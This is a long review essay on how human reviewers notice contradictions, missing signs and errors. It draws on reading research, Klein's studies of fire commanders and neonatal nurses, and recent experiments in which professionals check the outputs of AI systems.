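McNamara and Kintsch (1996), in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, explain that a reader builds the retrieval structure just by understanding the text. The reader doesn't prepare a route beforehand. Understanding connects the parts of the text into a network, and a later sentence that repeats a name or an idea gives access to that network. Part of what the reader builds is a situation model, which represents what the text describes rather than its wording. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) note that many researchers equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. A reader's model of the council's report would include the lamps, the districts and the savings, and the word "lamps" on page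 41 could remind the reader of the number on page 3.

Even in theory, this direct access is limited to recent information and to elements central to the structure, according to a passage from Ericsson and Kintsch that Hambrick quotes. A number from 38 pages earlier is not recent, so a reader should be able to retrieve it quickly only if they treated it as central when they read it.

### Interrupted reading

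Ericsson and Kintsch took much of their evidence on reading from experiments that Murray Glanzer and colleagues published in the 1980s. People read a paragraph with an arithmetic problem or an unrelated sentence after each sentence. The interruptions should have cleared the paragraph from working memory, but people understood it as well as they did without them. They took only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer to read the paragraph's next sentence, about the time one retrieval from long-term memory takes.

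McNamara and Kintsch tried to make the interruptions more disruptive. They had 72 students read paragraphs aloud. Half read about familiar subjects such as body fat, and half about unfamiliar ones such as Fourier transformations. They interrupted the students after each sentence, in the middle of each sentence, or only at the end of the paragraph. The table shows how much longer students took per sentence than when they were interrupted only at the end.

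| Interruption | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence, after each sentence | 0.41 s | 0.25 s |
| Unrelated sentence, mid-sentence | 0.54 s | 1.26 s |
| Arithmetic, after each sentence | 1.00 s | 0.86 s |
| Arithmetic, mid-sentence | 1.13 s | 1.78 s |

Interrupting students mid-sentence slowed them more when the subject was unfamiliar. The theory predicts this, because people who know little about a subject have more trouble building a retrieval structure from half a sentence. But arithmetic slowed students by about a second, more than twice the time a single retrieval takes, even when it followed a complete sentence on a familiar subject. Switching back from arithmetic may itself take time.

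Students recalled about 24% of the text wherever the interruptions came, so they didn't lose what they had read. But recalling ideas from a text is easier than relating them to one another.

Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, argued that the earlier experiments had tested too little, because readers could answer each of Glanzer's questions from a single line of the text. One question, for example, asked for an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter. Foroughi and colleagues used four-paragraph passages from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Their questions, about matters such as the author's attitude, required readers to connect several parts of the text. In the interrupted condition, students did arithmetic for 15 seconds between paragraphs.

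In the first experiment, 24 students answered an average of 10.8 of 16 questions correctly without interruptions and 9.0 with them. No student did better when interrupted. In a second experiment, with eight questions per condition, interruptions lowered scores on the connecting questions from 5.4 to 4.4 but hardly changed scores on questions about single facts (6.5 in both cases). In a third experiment, the screen went blank for 15 seconds before each interruption, and this pause removed almost all of the harm.

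Foroughi and colleagues concluded that readers need working memory to connect the parts of a text, and that the pause let them finish doing so before the arithmetic started. They also mention the possibility that students used the pause to set a "mental bookmark" for picking up the text again.

Delaney and Ericsson (2016), in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, replied that interruptions make the stored text harder to reach but don't erase it, and that readers have to restore access when they resume. They pointed out that the interrupted students kept most of their accuracy, and the scores support this. Guessing among five options would give about 3 correct answers out of 16, so interrupted students kept roughly three quarters of the uninterrupted students' advantage over guessing.

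Both sides accept that interruptions can harm comprehension, and the results show that much comprehension survives them. They disagree about whether readers never made the missing connections or made them but later had trouble retrieving them. The blank-screen evidence fits both explanations, because a pause could help readers either finish a connection or store a better cue. The experiments also come from one laboratory and used short passages, shown one paragraph at a time.

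Interruptions also harm some people more than others. In *Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?*, Foroughi (2016) found that interruptions made people with low working memory capacity worse at recognizing even single facts. That fits the weak correlation between working memory and finding delocalized defects in code.

A reviewer who has the whole report can also reread earlier parts. *Effects of interruption of eye movements and comprehension during reading* describes an experiment with four long texts, in which eye tracking showed that people reread more after interruptions. Rereading helps with the paragraph they were on, but someone who resumes a report at page 30 is unlikely to start again from page 3. A short summary might help. In the pilot studies of *Mitigating the Effects of Reading Interruptions by Providing Reviews and Previews* (2021), people preferred summaries of what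 they had already read, but summaries of what was coming next helped their comprehension more.

### Gobet's objections

Gobet, whose template theory is the main rival to Ericsson and Kintsch's, thinks they applied the idea of retrieval structures too broadly. In *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000), he accepts that digit memorisers such as DD and SF use these structures. Both improved enormously in under 100 hours of practice, and what they said while memorising, their response times and experiments on them support this explanation. But they were deliberately training their memory, and he doubts that experts whose work has another purpose develop the same kind of structure.

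Gobet also finds the theory too vague to test. Ericsson and Kintsch never define "pattern" or "schema", its central ideas, and they use "retrieval structure" for very different things. DD's structure took months to build and stayed the same from one list to the next. A reader builds a new structure for each text within seconds, and it becomes harder to use as more sentences follow. This decline matters in a long document, where many sentences separate page 3 from page 41.

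Gobet argues that some of the predictions the theory does make are wrong. A powerful retrieval structure should let experts store information in any order, but chess players remember pieces better when they hear them in familiar groups than in scrambled order. In one experiment, doctors recalled less of a case when they heard the symptoms out of order and the order mattered for the diagnosis. In several studies, doctors also recalled less about a case than people with intermediate training did. This may be because doctors usually have the patient's notes and don't need to memorise them. The same could be true of people who review documents.

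Ericsson and Kintsch answered in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots* (2000), and Gobet replied briefly in *Retrieval structures and schemata* (2000). According to Gobet, the exchange clarified that Ericsson and Kintsch's theory was not meant to explain memory experiments with chess players or doctors, because superior memory doesn't define expertise in those fields. It also clarified that retrieval structures and links to existing knowledge are not two independent mechanisms. The two sides still disagreed about whether experts' memory structures have slots, as templates do, and about how much a theory without a computer model can explain.

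Gobet also presented a computer version of the theory for chess in *Long-term working memory* (2000). Nearly two decades later, Delaney, who is sympathetic to the theory, still called for models that make precise predictions and suggested that psychologists may need both approaches.

Gobet agrees with Ericsson and Kintsch that experts store information in long-term memory faster than older theories allowed. None of these studies tested whether experienced reviewers do this with reports. Memory skills also tend to be narrow. Delaney describes a woman with no chess experience who learned in 50 hours to memorise chess positions, but could use what she had stored only to put pieces back on a board, not to play.

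### Readers who miss contradictions

A reader who remembers two conflicting statements must also compare them to notice the conflict. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes two ways a child can miss one. The child may not have both statements in memory, or may have both and never compare them.

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies. They remembered the information when asked about it, could draw the necessary inferences, and were generally willing to question the experimenter. They apparently had trouble comparing the conflicting statements. They noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones, which a reader has to infer.

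Older readers miss explicit contradictions too. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people short paragraphs containing two contradictory statements, and many didn't notice. When those who hadn't noticed later recalled the paragraph, they often left out one or both statements, or added something that explained the contradiction away.

Otero and Kintsch simulated this with a model in which reading a sentence first activates many related ideas. Ideas that fit together then strengthen one another, and the rest fade. If a reader believes too strongly in an early interpretation of the text, a statement that conflicts with it also fades, which explains why people forgot one of the statements. But a recall test comes after the reading, so it can't show whether people forgot the statement because it didn't fit or missed the contradiction because they had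 already forgotten the statement.

Readers can miss a contradiction even between neighbouring sentences. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told people to look for contradictions in texts that contained such pairs. Some readers still missed them and rated their own understanding as high, especially when the two sentences came at the end of a three-paragraph text. A reviewer's confidence that a document is consistent is therefore weak evidence that it is.

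Reading times are a more sensitive measure than asking people what they noticed. Rapp's *Revising what readers know* describes 1998 experiments by Edward O'Brien and colleagues in which a character, Mary, ordered a cheeseburger and fries. Readers slowed down at the order if the story had earlier described her as a vegetarian. A common explanation is that words automatically activate related information in the reader's long-term memory, including information from much earlier in the text.

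Readers still had some difficulty when the story had qualified the earlier description, for example by explaining that Mary no longer avoided meat. So automatic reminding seems to depend on whether two passages are related, not on whether they really conflict. It can help a reader recall page 3, but it's unreliable for deciding whether anything is wrong. Slower reading also isn't the same as detecting an error in a review, because a reader can hesitate for half a second and carry on without commenting.

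Ordinary reading may even encourage people to let contradictions go. Richter and Singer (2017) use "updating" for what readers do when new information requires them to change their picture of a situation. Someone reading a story can sensibly conclude that Mary has changed her mind, but a reviewer who does the same with the lamps will mentally replace 12,400 with 11,400 and never mention the discrepancy.

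Comparing several documents should be harder still. Different authors often use different words for the same thing, so one document contains fewer cues to another. The reader also has to remember who made each claim, because a report that gives two different lamp counts in its author's own voice contains an error, while one that attributes them to two witnesses may accurately record what they said. Internet forums pose this difficulty within a single page. Earlier research had shown that students often struggle to identify contradictions in science texts, so Kammerer, Keck and Starauschek tested a short lesson on contradictions with 129 high-school students, using a forum text, in *Effects of a short classroom intervention on students’ identification of contradictions*.

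### Whether subject knowledge helps

A statement can conflict with another statement in the text or with something the reader already knows. Suppose the agent had also written that the lamps burn for 7,000 hours a year. A reader who knows it is dark for only about half of the year's 8,760 hours can reject this without remembering the rest of the report.

Subject knowledge could help people notice when a document gives a figure as 12,400 and later as 11,400. Anyone can see that the two numbers differ, but a reader who knows the subject may find the first one easier to remember. In McNamara and Kintsch's experiment, students recalled 30% of the texts on familiar subjects and 16% of those on unfamiliar ones. The texts also differed in other ways, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap, and the experiment didn't test whether students noticed errors.

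Knowledge can also make a reader miss a contradiction. Otero and Kintsch thought that some of their readers trusted their prior beliefs too much, and experts have more such beliefs. A council engineer might read the table and assume that it leaves out the 1,000 lamps in parks. That could be true, but if the engineer doesn't check, the council may budget for savings of £25,000 a year that it will never make.

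Subject knowledge also doesn't replace skill with language. In *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production*, Kellogg had 80 students write about baseball and found that knowledge of the game and verbal ability contributed separately to how well they wrote. The same might be true of reviewing. But none of these studies planted contradictions in a long document and compared how many of them experts and novices found, so it remains a reasonable guess that subject knowledge helps with cross-checking.

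### From page 3 to page 41

A reviewer can catch the error in the lamp report from memory only if they remember the exact number, which readers don't normally do. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) propose a model in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* in which readers reduce a text to its main points, guided by a schema that determines what is relevant. A reader who wants to know whether the project is worthwhile may remember "thousands of lamps, large savings" and forget the figure of 12,400. An experienced reviewer might realise that the savings depend on the number of lamps, expect that number to come up again, and memorise it.

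The table on page 41 then has to remind the reader of the number on page 3. The word "lamps" is a good cue. If the agent had headed the table "Lighting columns by district", a reader who didn't know that lighting columns are lamp posts might never think of page 3. A reader who did know might also remember that some posts carry two lamps, another possible reason for the difference.

The reviewer then has to compare the table with the figure of 12,400. The table has no total, so finding the contradiction means adding 4,100, 3,300, 2,900 and 1,100 while keeping 12,400 in mind. A reviewer who doesn't already suspect an error has little reason to do the sum, and an interruption at this point, such as a phone call, could easily end the attempt.

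Finally, the reviewer has to decide that the difference deserves a comment. A question is enough, such as "Page 3 has 12,400 lamps, but this table adds up to 11,400. Which is right?" If a reviewer had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, and the steps were independent, they would catch the error only 41% of the time.

A written list of claims can take over much of the work:

| What the number describes | Value | Page |
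|---|---|---|
| Street lamps in the city | 12,400 | 3 |
| Street lamps in the city, sum of four districts | 11,400 | 41 |
| Yearly saving per lamp | £25 | 3 |
| Yearly saving in total | £310,000 | 3 |

The reviewer no longer has to remember the exact number, and sorting the list by subject puts the conflicting values next to each other. Sorting also leaves far fewer pairs to compare. If a report's 300 statements fall into 60 subjects with five statements each, only 600 of the 44,850 possible pairs concern the same subject. At five seconds per pair, the reviewer could compare those 600 in 50 minutes.

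Searching the document is a weaker substitute. A search for "12,400" finds only the places where the agent repeated that number, not the table that conflicts with it. A search for "lamps" would find the table, unless its heading used a different term.

The reviewer still has to choose which claims to list, which takes some of the same foresight as choosing what to remember. If they don't add up the district figures, they won't list the 11,400 total. They also have to recognise that lamps and lighting columns may belong under the same subject, and find out whether the missing 1,000 lamps are in the parks.

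## Fire commanders and neonatal nurses: noticing what is missing or unexpected

A fire officer or a nurse has to notice trouble while it is still developing and may have only minutes to act, whereas someone reviewing a report can go back and check a figure. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began studying people who work under this kind of time pressure in the 1980s, mainly by interviewing them about difficult cases from their own work.

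### A fire that was too hot and too quiet

The best-known case comes from Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998). A lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. They sprayed water on the flames twice, but the fire roared back each time, and they retreated a few steps. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, and the lieutenant hadn't known the house had a basement.

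He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. When the interviewers questioned him closely, he recalled that the water had done less than it should have, and that the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire would make it. It was also very quiet, although a fire that hot is normally noisy. The main fire was in the basement, so the water wasn't reaching it, the heat was rising from below, and the floor muffled the sound.

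The lieutenant had detected a problem without diagnosing it. That was enough, because leaving was a sensible response to almost anything that could have caused the mismatch.

### Babies who stop crying

Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, studied nurses who care for very premature babies. These babies can develop sepsis, an infection that spreads through the body and can kill them before antibiotics take effect. A blood culture can detect sepsis but takes 24 hours, according to an extract from one of Klein's later books on the bookseller Biblio's website. Experienced nurses could often detect it sooner, sometimes while tests were still negative.

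*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* describes a 1993 paper for which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience. When Crandall asked the nurses how they recognised sepsis, they credited intuition or experience and had nothing to add. She then asked each nurse to describe a particular baby, and they remembered in detail what had caught their attention. She compiled their answers into a list of warning signs and checked it with specialists.

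Almost half of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and some were the opposite of those in adults. Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but premature babies become less so. An experienced nurse will worry if a tiny baby who has always cried when lifted for weighing one day doesn't cry.

Many of the signs mean little on their own. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, describes the same difficulty with a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. Its early signs can look like those of an underdeveloped digestive system, and nurses have to notice when several minor signs occur together.

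Crandall turned the nurses' signs into training materials that used stories to show new nurses each sign in context. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, so the list of signs is less likely to reflect the habits of one ward, but the study doesn't show how many infections the nurses caught or missed.

### What the interviews can show

The researchers used an interview technique called the critical decision method, which *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes in stages. The expert first gives a short account of a challenging incident. The interviewer then goes through it again to build a timeline, identifies the main judgments, and asks what information the expert had at each point. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions. Interviewers ask what information people remember using rather than why they made a decision,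 because people are often wrong about their own reasons.

They can be wrong about the information too. During the 1991 Gulf War, Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar blip and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile, though it looked just like the American aircraft that had been flying over the same area. Riley waited about 40 seconds for an altitude reading, then shot down the object, which was a missile.

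Riley told Klein's team that he had seen the blip accelerate, but the recording showed it moving at a constant speed. He also said he had known by the second sweep of the radar, but seeing acceleration takes at least three. A British researcher, Rob Ellis, suggested another explanation. The missile flew lower than the aircraft, so the coast hid it from the radar for longer and it first appeared farther out to sea than usual. That could have made it seem very fast. Riley agreed this might be right, but nobody tested it.

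The lieutenant's account has a similar weakness. He knew about the basement by the time of the interview, and that may have affected what he remembered about the heat and the quiet. Klein and his co-authors accept that memory can distort these accounts and treat them as a source of hypotheses.

Interviews also tend to favour successes. In *Sources of Power*, Klein says his team was in effect asking the fire commanders for "their best stories". The nurses' accounts did include failures, and more than half of them cried during the interviews as they remembered babies who had died, close calls, or signs they had missed. But false alarms are probably scarce, because an officer who evacuates a house that turns out to be safe doesn't have much of a story to tell.

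Unless we know how often an expert raises false alarms, we can't tell whether they are good at distinguishing danger from safety or just quick to suspect danger. Riley had warned his crew shortly before the attack that the Iraqis were likely to fire, so he may have needed less evidence than usual to suspect an attack. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, were also convinced they were under threat when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down.

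The nurses' false alarms matter because sepsis is uncommon. *Impact of Physician Characteristics on Late-Onset Sepsis (LOS) Evaluation in the NICU* reports that sepsis beginning more than three days after birth occurs in 2% to 5% of admissions to neonatal intensive care. At that rate, most of a good nurse's alarms could be false, as could most of a good reviewer's alarms about rare errors in an agent's log. That might be acceptable when a missed case can kill a baby, but a collection of remembered successes wouldn't show how many alarms were false.

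### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein based his model of recognition-primed decisions on interviews with 26 experienced fire commanders about 32 incidents. In over 80% of 156 decisions, the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and the typical response to it. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco found evidence of a comparison between possible actions in fewer than 12%. The researchers had expected the commanders to compare two actions, since there was too little time to consider more.

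In the model, recognition tells a person which cues matter, what to expect, which goals are reasonable and what action is typical. The model might describe the kitchen fire like this:

| What recognition supplies | In the kitchen fire |
|---|---|
| Cues | Where the flames are and how they respond to water |
| Expectations | The water will weaken the fire, the living room won't be very hot, and a hotter fire will be louder |
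| Goal | Put the fire out before it spreads |
| Action | Spray the kitchen from inside the house |

A person who has any doubt about the action tests it by imagining it carried out. A commander who plans to send a crew up a ladder might picture them climbing past a window that is about to burst, and so move the ladder. If the commander can't fix the plan, they consider the next most typical action. They stop at the first one that should work, without looking for the best.

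When something violates their expectations, people have to reconsider what kind of situation they are in. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) says they may do this by building a story that accounts for all the information. If they can think of several stories, they judge which is the most plausible. The lieutenant instead moved his crew to safety before he had an explanation.

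People can find errors in a plan by imagining it being carried out, but Klein found that these mental simulations rarely involved more than three factors and usually ran for about six steps. A log of 260 actions is far too long to simulate this way unless the reviewer can group the actions into a few large steps.

Klein also reports that the model accounted for 50% to 95% of decisions in later studies of people such as tank platoon leaders and design engineers. He developed the model himself, and much of the evidence comes from people's reports of their own thinking. Someone who considered a second option for half a second and rejected it might not remember doing so. The figures also don't measure how good the decisions were.

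### How an expectation makes an absence visible

In another incident from the 1991 war, an American naval commander received a report that the Iraqis had fired an Exocet missile in his direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, then noticed that no other ship in the area had mentioned a missile. If the report was true, the other ships should have been detecting the missile and warning one another. He correctly concluded that the report was probably false.

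The silence was informative only because the commander expected other ships to report a real missile. As an invented example, suppose he initially thought the report equally likely to be true or false. If there was a 90% chance that another ship would report a real missile, and no chance that one would report a missile that didn't exist, silence would lower the probability of a real missile from 50% to about 9%. If the chance of another ship reporting a real missile was only 50%, the probability would fall to 33%. Even 9% is too high to ignore, and the commander kept his defences ready while he turned his attention to other matters.

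Experts may find it hard to explain such judgments because they are reacting to something that didn't happen. The lieutenant could point to the flames, but he could notice the quiet only because he had some idea of how loud the fire should be. Similarly, an engineer reading an agent's log has to expect a final test run to notice that it is missing.

People without such expectations are poor at learning from absences. In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst had college students work out what made some displays of symbols "good". The students did much better when a distinctive symbol appeared only in the good displays than when it appeared only in the bad ones, although the symbol was equally informative. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and other researchers had already found it in pigeons.

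One reason may be that so many things are absent at once. A quiet baby is also not coughing, not shaking and not feeding, and a new nurse has no way to know which of these matters. The experiment did not compare experts with novices, so it doesn't prove that experience solves the problem. But it suggests that new nurses could take a long time to learn by themselves that a missing cry matters, whereas a colleague could tell them in a sentence.

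### Do warning signs simply add up?

In a management journal in 1986, Cowan proposed that discrepancies between what a person observes and what they want build up until they cross a threshold, at which point the person notices them and decides whether there is a problem.

Klein and colleagues tested this idea against incidents from their earlier interviews, a collection of more than 1,000, and against eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. In an earlier version of the work, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) selected 52 incidents that involved noticing a problem.

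Their main example is a nurse who was training a newcomer. Near the end of a shift, she walked past a baby in the newcomer's care and noticed that its skin was mottled and an odd colour, and its belly slightly rounded. She saw on the chart that the baby's temperature had dropped over four readings. A small wound from a blood test was still bleeding after several minutes. The newcomer said the baby seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who immediately started antibiotics.

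The newcomer had noticed the baby's temperature falling, but she thought the baby was cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her instructor took the drop as a sign of illness. The newcomer had been watching the baby all along, so she should have become worried first if detection only required counting signs.

Klein and colleagues conclude that the hard part is recognising that something is a sign at all. They also argue that people notice differences from what they expect, rather than from what they want. The distinction matters in the case of the quiet baby, because a nurse would normally want a baby to lie calmly on the scales.

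The evidence against Cowan's model is weaker than Klein and colleagues sometimes suggest. They write that the nurse detected the problem at first glance, much as radiologists get the gist of a mammogram in half a second. But elsewhere they write that the mottled skin only made her more alert, and that she detected the problem after connecting the skin with other signs. They also state that none of their cases fit Cowan's model, shortly after describing a strategy they call consistent with it. They did not code the incidents or count how many fit each explanation.

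A more flexible version of the threshold idea, in which expertise determines how much weight each sign gets, could also explain the case. The instructor might give mottled skin a lot of weight and the newcomer almost none. The case is therefore good evidence against a model that simply counts obvious signs, but not against every model in which evidence accumulates.

### Reframing and explaining away

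Klein and colleagues prefer to describe detection as reframing. A frame is the story or schema a person uses to make sense of events. It influences what they notice, which can in turn lead them to question the frame. The experienced nurse already had a frame for a baby with sepsis, and the falling temperature fitted it. On this view, the newcomer could probably see the colour of the baby's skin but had no alternative frame that would have made it important.

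A single obvious fact can also show that a frame is wrong. In a naval exercise, a commander who expected a raid by about 40 aircraft took the first six to be its leading group. When more than 30 others appeared from a different direction, he realized that the six had been a distraction. Detecting the second group took no special skill, since it was clearly visible on radar.

Klein and colleagues suspect that explaining away several small discrepancies makes a person more committed to the original frame, until it suddenly collapses. Their paper raises this as a question for future research and reports no experiment. To test it, researchers could show one group several small discrepancies that are easy to explain away, then give that group and a second group the same decisive evidence. Cowan's model implies that the first group would change its mind sooner, while Klein and colleagues predict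 that it would take longer.

Experts may be especially prone to explaining away anomalies, because they can think of more possible explanations. Klein and colleagues cite research by De Keyser and Woods on operators of nuclear power plants and steel mills, who often began with a reasonable interpretation and kept it after the situation had changed. People who arrived later and weren't committed to the first interpretation often found the problem.

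But explaining something away is sometimes right. One nurse was caring for an unusually large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, all of which suggested low blood sugar. A quick test put the level between 45 and 90, above the danger line of 45. The nurse repeated the test several times but kept doubting the result, wondering whether the strips were faulty or she had used them wrongly. She finally asked someone from the laboratory to do a proper test, which showed a level of 25.

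Like the operators, she had rejected evidence that contradicted her belief, but she also looked for better evidence that could have proved her wrong. A reviewer who suspects that an odd line of code has an innocent explanation can likewise check whether the explanation is true.

*Sources of Power* describes a similar view held by the psychologist Marvin Cohen. He thinks people are often wise to explain away a mild discrepancy, since the evidence may be unreliable, but should keep track of how often they do it. In one of his training exercises, military officers imagine that a crystal ball has shown their explanation to be wrong, but not why. They then have to find another explanation that fits the same evidence.

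What people are looking for may also matter. In about half of the nursing incidents that Klein and colleagues reviewed, the nurses were already alert, which helped them see the significance of early signs. Skilled weather forecasters start by looking for the "problem of the day", while less skilled ones often try only to make the best estimate. But these are descriptions of people at work, and someone may seem more alert in a story that ends with a discovery.

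Klein and colleagues also predicted that people would be slower to notice early signs of trouble if a computer gave them an assessment than if they formed their own. They mention one experiment in which people missed flaws in a machine's recommendations, and another in which people handled difficult cases better when the machine commented on their reasoning instead of making recommendations.

### When intuition deserves trust

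Daniel Kahneman had reason to distrust intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He later became known for showing how intuitive judgments go wrong.

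He and Klein spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. They also agreed that it can develop only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and people have enough practice, with rapid, clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions depends on conditions like these.

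Kahneman and Klein think fires and sick babies meet the first condition, because there are probably early signs that a building will collapse or that an infection is developing. Share prices don't, because a price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-term political events don't either, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, experts forecast them no better than untrained newspaper readers did. An environment can be regular without being certain, as in poker, where a good player still loses some hands but learns which bets are favourable.

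People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early 20th century, a physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is skilled. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's chances to learn from it. They also warn that skill is often uneven even within one job. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

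These conditions help explain how the lieutenant could correctly notice that the fire was odd, even if he had never met a hidden basement fire before. He needed only plenty of experience with ordinary kitchen fires, though identifying the cause would have required more. Reviewers may similarly learn to notice unfamiliar errors by seeing a lot of sound work, as long as they find out which work was sound.

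His second condition is harder to judge. If he had ordered his crew out of many safe houses, he might have learned from some of those mistakes, but he could also have felt each time that his caution was justified. Reviewers have the opposite problem when nobody discovers an error they approved, because they may come to trust a feeling that should have worried them.

### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

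Kahneman and Klein still differed, mostly in emphasis and attitude. Both accepted that most intuitive judgments work well and some don't, but they had different hunches about how often intuition fails. Kahneman was still fascinated by persistent errors, and Klein still disliked the word "bias". In a comment published by Edge, Kahneman called Klein "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition".

Kahneman and Klein also differed on replacing expert judgment with formal rules. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, statistical or mechanical methods beat human judgment in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in eight. Both agreed that such methods have an advantage when cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently. But Kahneman tended to see resistance to these methods as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein was sceptical of them because they are difficult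 to put into practice.

Both liked a method of Klein's called the premortem. Members of a team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, then take two minutes to write down all the reasons why. This makes it acceptable for people to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. It also makes them look for ways the plan could go wrong, much as Cohen's crystal ball makes people look for ways an explanation could be wrong.

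They also agreed that people must supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and that this is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. In one recent experiment, physicians did not notice an AI getting worse.

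## Professionals checking the work of AI systems: experiments of 2025 and 2026

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people classify recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI. The AI's advice became less reliable in steps, until every answer was wrong. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians, who work under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians.

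### An AI that got steadily worse

Each participant judged 40 recordings, half normal and half abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, so that nine were correct in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. They had told participants the AI was 96% accurate. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

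Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Making people commit to an answer first is a "cognitive forcing" technique, which should stop them from simply adopting the AI's view.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants rejected 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% they would have rejected by guessing.

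Forming a view first didn't help. In the last block, participants who had classified the recordings beforehand got 52% correct in the end, compared with 65% for the others. A simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the gap could be due to chance and the technique may not have done any harm. But these participants' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in earlier ones, and more accurate than their final answers, because they had replaced correct answers of their own with the AI's wrong ones.

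One reason may be that a disagreement shows that either the physician or the AI is wrong, but not which. Suppose a physician working alone judges 75% of recordings correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The physician would disagree with the AI about three times in the first block, four or five times in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the fourth. A physician who believes that the AI is 96% accurate could take these disagreements as a sign of their own poor hearing. The ratings give this idea some support, because participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, although those answers had not become less accurate.

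Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. No group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so we don't know how many people would have reported a decline that never happened. Many participants evidently rejected particular recommendations without noticing the trend.

Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to these results. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because just 11 participants were experienced physicians and about one in ten of the sample worked in cardiology. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of scores, a simple comparison would have reliably detected a lead for the experienced physicians in the last block only if it was at least about 24 percentage points.

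Radiologists may benefit more from experience. *AI Output Quality Governance* (Sneider, 2026) repeats figures from a radiology study in which wrong AI predictions lowered very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%. If these second-hand figures are right, the two groups were almost equally accurate without the wrong predictions, and experience reduced the loss of accuracy by more than a third. But even the very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

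### Slips and conceptual errors

People can miss an AI's error because they defer to the AI or because they don't know enough to see that anything is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the second reason can matter. In this experiment, 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions, a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and rules for deciding whether the figure was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.

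The researchers planted errors like those language models had made on this task. They scored seven tables per person, four with an error and three without.

| Type of error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake or wrong digit | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or the wrong scope | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks one of the rules | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two types by comparing the statement with the table, but they had to understand what counts as a company's emissions to catch the last. The seven scored tables contained only four errors, so the 31% probably comes from a single table, and a different conceptual error might have been easier or harder to catch.

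People had similar trouble with a correct figure from a BlackBerry report, which only 21% accepted. To see that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either the average for the local grid or the particular supply they buy. The same lack of knowledge seems to have led people to miss an error in one table and reject a correct figure in another. Too much trust in the AI wouldn't explain both mistakes, because it would have led people to accept the BlackBerry figure.

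Participants also spent no longer on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) than on correct ones (55 seconds). Readers of stories, by contrast, tend to slow down at a contradiction even when they don't mention it.

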